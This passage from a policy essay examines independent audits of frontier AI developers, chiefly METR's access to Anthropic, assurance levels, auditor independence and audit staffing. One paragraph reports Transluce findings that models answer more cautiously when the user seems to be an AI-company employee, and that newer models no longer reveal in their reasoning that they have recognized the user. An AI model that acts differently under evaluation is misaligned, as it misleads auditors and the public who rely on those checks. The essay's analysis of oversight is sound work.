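Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for evaluators inside companies, and OpenAI has promised something similar, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. But each company would select its own private evaluators and could decline to renew their contracts, which it couldn't do with government evaluators. However, a hostile administration could use government evaluators to harass one developer and go easy on another, and Congress could cut their budget. *Frontier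 AI Auditing* favours private auditors partly because its contributors don't want to rely entirely on governments for technical expertise and speed. Many of those contributors work for organizations that evaluate or might evaluate AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in who does the auditing.

### What each level of audit can establish

The word "audit" can mean anything from a week reviewing some documents to months of work inside a company. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author is Miles Brundage, therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence a reader should have in an audit's conclusions.

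AAL-1 offers limited assurance, because auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can mostly judge only a particular system. This is the best that auditors do in practice today, and the paper recommends it as a minimum for frontier AI. The paper's near-term goal for the leading companies is AAL-2, where auditors see more private information, depend less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole. Bodkin and colleagues add that from AAL-2 upwards, audits take months and include interviews with staff about how things are done in practice.

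AAL-3 would leave even fewer of the company's claims untested. At AAL-4, which offers very high assurance, auditors could rule out any deception serious enough to change their conclusions. The paper considers neither level feasible yet.

Auditors could check, for example, Anthropic's statement that Claude led 26% of its AI research in August. The second column below illustrates what they might examine at each level, but these illustrations are not the paper's own requirements.

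| Level | What auditors might examine | What they could then conclude | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The grading method and a set of records that the company supplies | The company applied its method correctly to those records | Yes |
| AAL-2 | Records that the auditors pick at random, staff interviews and computing logs | 26% is a fair description, unless the company hid some of its work | A near-term goal |
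| AAL-3 | Records that the auditors collect themselves from every research system | 26% holds even if some of the company's own accounts are wrong | No |
| AAL-4 | The same, with ways to detect forged logs and undeclared chips | The company isn't misleading the auditors about the figure | No |

For an AAL-2 check, the auditors would first need the complete list of work records behind Anthropic's index, including code changes, agent transcripts and Slack messages. They would also need the instructions for the AI system that graded them. They could then draw a random sample and have people grade it again. If they regraded 300 records and found that AI had led 26% of them, the margin of error would be about

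1.96 × √(0.26 × 0.74 / 300) ≈ 5 percentage points.

To reduce the margin to two points, they would need about 1,850 records.

The auditors would also have to ask staff about any direction they gave that wasn't recorded. These interviews should be private, because an engineer may be reluctant to contradict the official figure in front of a manager.

Computing logs like those that Larsen and Dean propose would help the auditors find work that the index had missed. If the auditors used them to find a missing platform that accounted for a tenth of all the research, the true AI-led share would be about 23% if people had led all the work on that platform and 33% if AI had led it all. A missing platform could therefore distort the figure more than sampling error would.

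The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard would not be enough for checking what developers report. It is a voluntary checklist that outside evaluators can use to show they had a basic level of independence, access and transparency. According to Bodkin and colleagues, it covers access to AI systems, data and documentation but doesn't require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system. An evaluator who met AEF-1 could test how good a model is at research, but would need most of the access that AEF-1 doesn't require to find out how much of the company's research the model had led.

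### METR's access to Anthropic

METR's 11-week assessment of how fast Anthropic's research is speeding up is the best available test of what assessors can achieve with access. It probably comes closest to AAL-2, since METR saw a wide range of private data and interviewed staff. But it relied on the company more than a full audit at that level should, because two Anthropic researchers spent a lot of time collecting and analysing data for it.

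Pistillo and colleagues complain that Anthropic redacted most of the decisive evidence. METR confirms this, although it could publish its main conclusions about risk freely. According to Mowshowitz, METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. The public version omits the analysis of what might hold back further progress, and even the detailed list of the data that METR saw.

METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. In a passage that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, METR also acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

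Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. In a statement reproduced by Chan and Huamani, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said that Anthropic is still weighing the decision.

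These are good reasons not to publish the evidence, but they don't apply to showing it to a regulator in confidence. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should subpoena Anthropic for the full report. California's November proposals would make such disclosure routine by requiring verification organizations to give state regulators their unredacted findings.

Pistillo and colleagues, citing METR's assessment, report that METR planned to check what share of Anthropic's computing power goes to safety, but the check was abandoned. McCandlish's statement gives no reason. Anthropic's own estimate of that share therefore still lacks this kind of outside check.

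Some of the limits on access may also have affected METR's conclusions. Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant data that it considered too sensitive, and the interviews avoided certain topics. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, METR explains that its view of what might slow progress changed several times as it received more detailed information, so it isn't confident in its current view. The information it didn't receive might have changed that view again.

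Even so, outsiders with access have found things that readers of Anthropic's public documents could not. When METR reviewed the company's February risk report, it found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration, though it agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. Brinsa adds in Anthropic's favour that the company thought its private estimate of the acceleration was more likely to be too high than too low.

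Since October, six METR employees have worked inside Anthropic under a separate agreement. They have company laptops, office space and about the same access as the company's own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can dispute these in public without revealing the redacted material.

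Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. If "architecture" includes the number of parameters, METR can't use the standard formula to check how much computing power went into training a model and has to estimate it from chip records instead.

METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is creating three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in that tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. "Independently evaluated" could mean two very different things at the same company, which is a good reason for a law to specify evaluators' minimum access and their right to publish.

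### Whether auditors can stay independent

METR takes no payment for its evaluations. Scripps News reports that it is funded by donations, although AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, partly for its own research and engineering. Taking no payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest but leaves another. CalMatters reports that Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them.

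An auditor that charged fees would feel this pressure more strongly, because frontier developers are so few. A firm with five clients paying equal fees would lose a fifth of its income if one left. The companies also bargain over what reviewers may publish. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over publication because they were worried about their trade secrets, though a source said Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

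Auditors who work inside a company may also grow too close to its staff. For the Scientific American article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo expects embedded auditors to make friends at staff drinks and then find it difficult to criticize the company. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

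But Chiodo also insists that auditors need access to people above all. He thinks an auditor who receives a million documents can get no more done than one who receives none. Auditors therefore have to spend time with staff without becoming too close to them, and rotating auditors is one way to manage this. If an auditor needs three months to learn how a company works, learning would take up half of a six-month posting but only about 8% of a three-year one. Postings of two or three years seem a reasonable compromise, especially if a colleague outside the company reviews the auditor's conclusions.

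Soft pressure doesn't seem to have silenced METR, which published a much less comfortable account of Anthropic's pace than the company's own public report. This is encouraging but not a very hard test, because Amodei was already arguing that AI was speeding up AI research, and McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The pressure would be greater if a finding could stop a training run. Companies might also invite a less stubborn evaluator next time.

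If officials assigned the auditors, a company could no longer replace one for being too critical. Officials could have favourites, but the state could limit this by drawing at random from the licensed auditors with the right expertise. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes other safeguards, including standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors in either direction. AB 1405's 12-month rule covers people who move from the company to the auditor. A waiting period for moves in the other direction matters too, because an auditor who hopes for a job at the company may be too lenient.

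The paper also recommends an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, so a firm that did weak audits to please its clients would risk losing every client.

### Whether there are enough qualified people

METR's team of six is very small for a company of Anthropic's size, which has a little over 3,500 staff and around 30,000 agents at work at any one time. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of experience to draw on. He still prefers the arrangement to having none, and would treat it as a pilot that should grow as the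 models become more capable.

The shortage goes beyond one company. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because nobody can audit a role they don't understand. Frontier companies employ many of the people who could do this work. Experts on AI oversight also move between institutions. Of the contributors to the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, which Ziosi co-wrote, one now works for Anthropic, another for OpenAI and a third for the California office that receives developers' reports. Such moves spread expertise, but a strict waiting period after each one would keep a scarce expert out of some of the work.

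Auditors could check a few important figures every quarter instead of examining everything. Regrading 300 records at 20 minutes each would take 100 hours, or less than two weeks for two people. Interviews and computing logs would take more time, but six people could probably complete the quarterly checks, although they couldn't vouch for the whole company. A law could begin with the AI-led share of research, the division of computing power and the list of decisions reserved for people. *Frontier AI Auditing* also suggests that auditors form consortia, subcontract specialist work and automate routine checks.

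An AI system that helps the auditors may share blind spots with the agents whose work it examines, so the auditors could have people regrade part of the sample to see how often the system errs.

More staff wouldn't solve every problem, because audit methods are also unsettled. Krywko reports that there is no standard for a rigorous audit of a frontier company. Models may also behave differently during an audit. Researchers at the nonprofit Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI company's employee. Older models' written reasoning sometimes mentioned recognizing the user, but newer models' reasoning no longer does, so auditors would find the effect harder to spot.

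Chiodo proposes sampling what a model does when it has no indication that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that a random sample of past behaviour doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems. His objection matters most for tests of what a model might do in future. To check a figure such as the AI-led share, auditors only need to know what has already happened, and the agents did the sampled work before anyone selected it for review.

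### Leaks, liability and out-of-date findings

Every additional person who sees a company's research plans could leak them. If officials rotated auditors among competing developers, an auditor might unintentionally carry one company's methods to the next. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, product testers and possible buyers. It suggests showing the most sensitive material only to part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could analyze information too sensitive to share directly and give the auditors the result. The auditors would have to trust that system, so this method suits supporting details better than the main evidence.

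If passing an audit reduces a company's liability for an accident, a company that can choose its auditor will look for a lenient one. A law could limit this reduction to matters the auditor examined, and deny it to any company that misled its auditor. Auditors also need some protection from liability, since a firm that could be ruined by one missed fault might refuse the work or write a report too vague to be useful. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends protecting auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practice.

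An accurate audit can also give false assurance if people rely on it too long. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems. On the S-curve used earlier to illustrate trigger levels, an AI-led share of 26% would rise to 67% within three months. A yearly audit like the one in Illinois could confirm the 26% figure and remain the latest official finding for months after the share had reached 67%.

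The paper therefore proposes that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw the finding automatically when an assumption no longer holds. For the AI-led share, a finding might lapse when the figure moves by ten percentage points, when a new model starts doing research or when the company changes its grading method. The developer would have to tell the regulator as soon as any of these happened, and the auditors could then recheck the AI-led share without repeating the whole audit.
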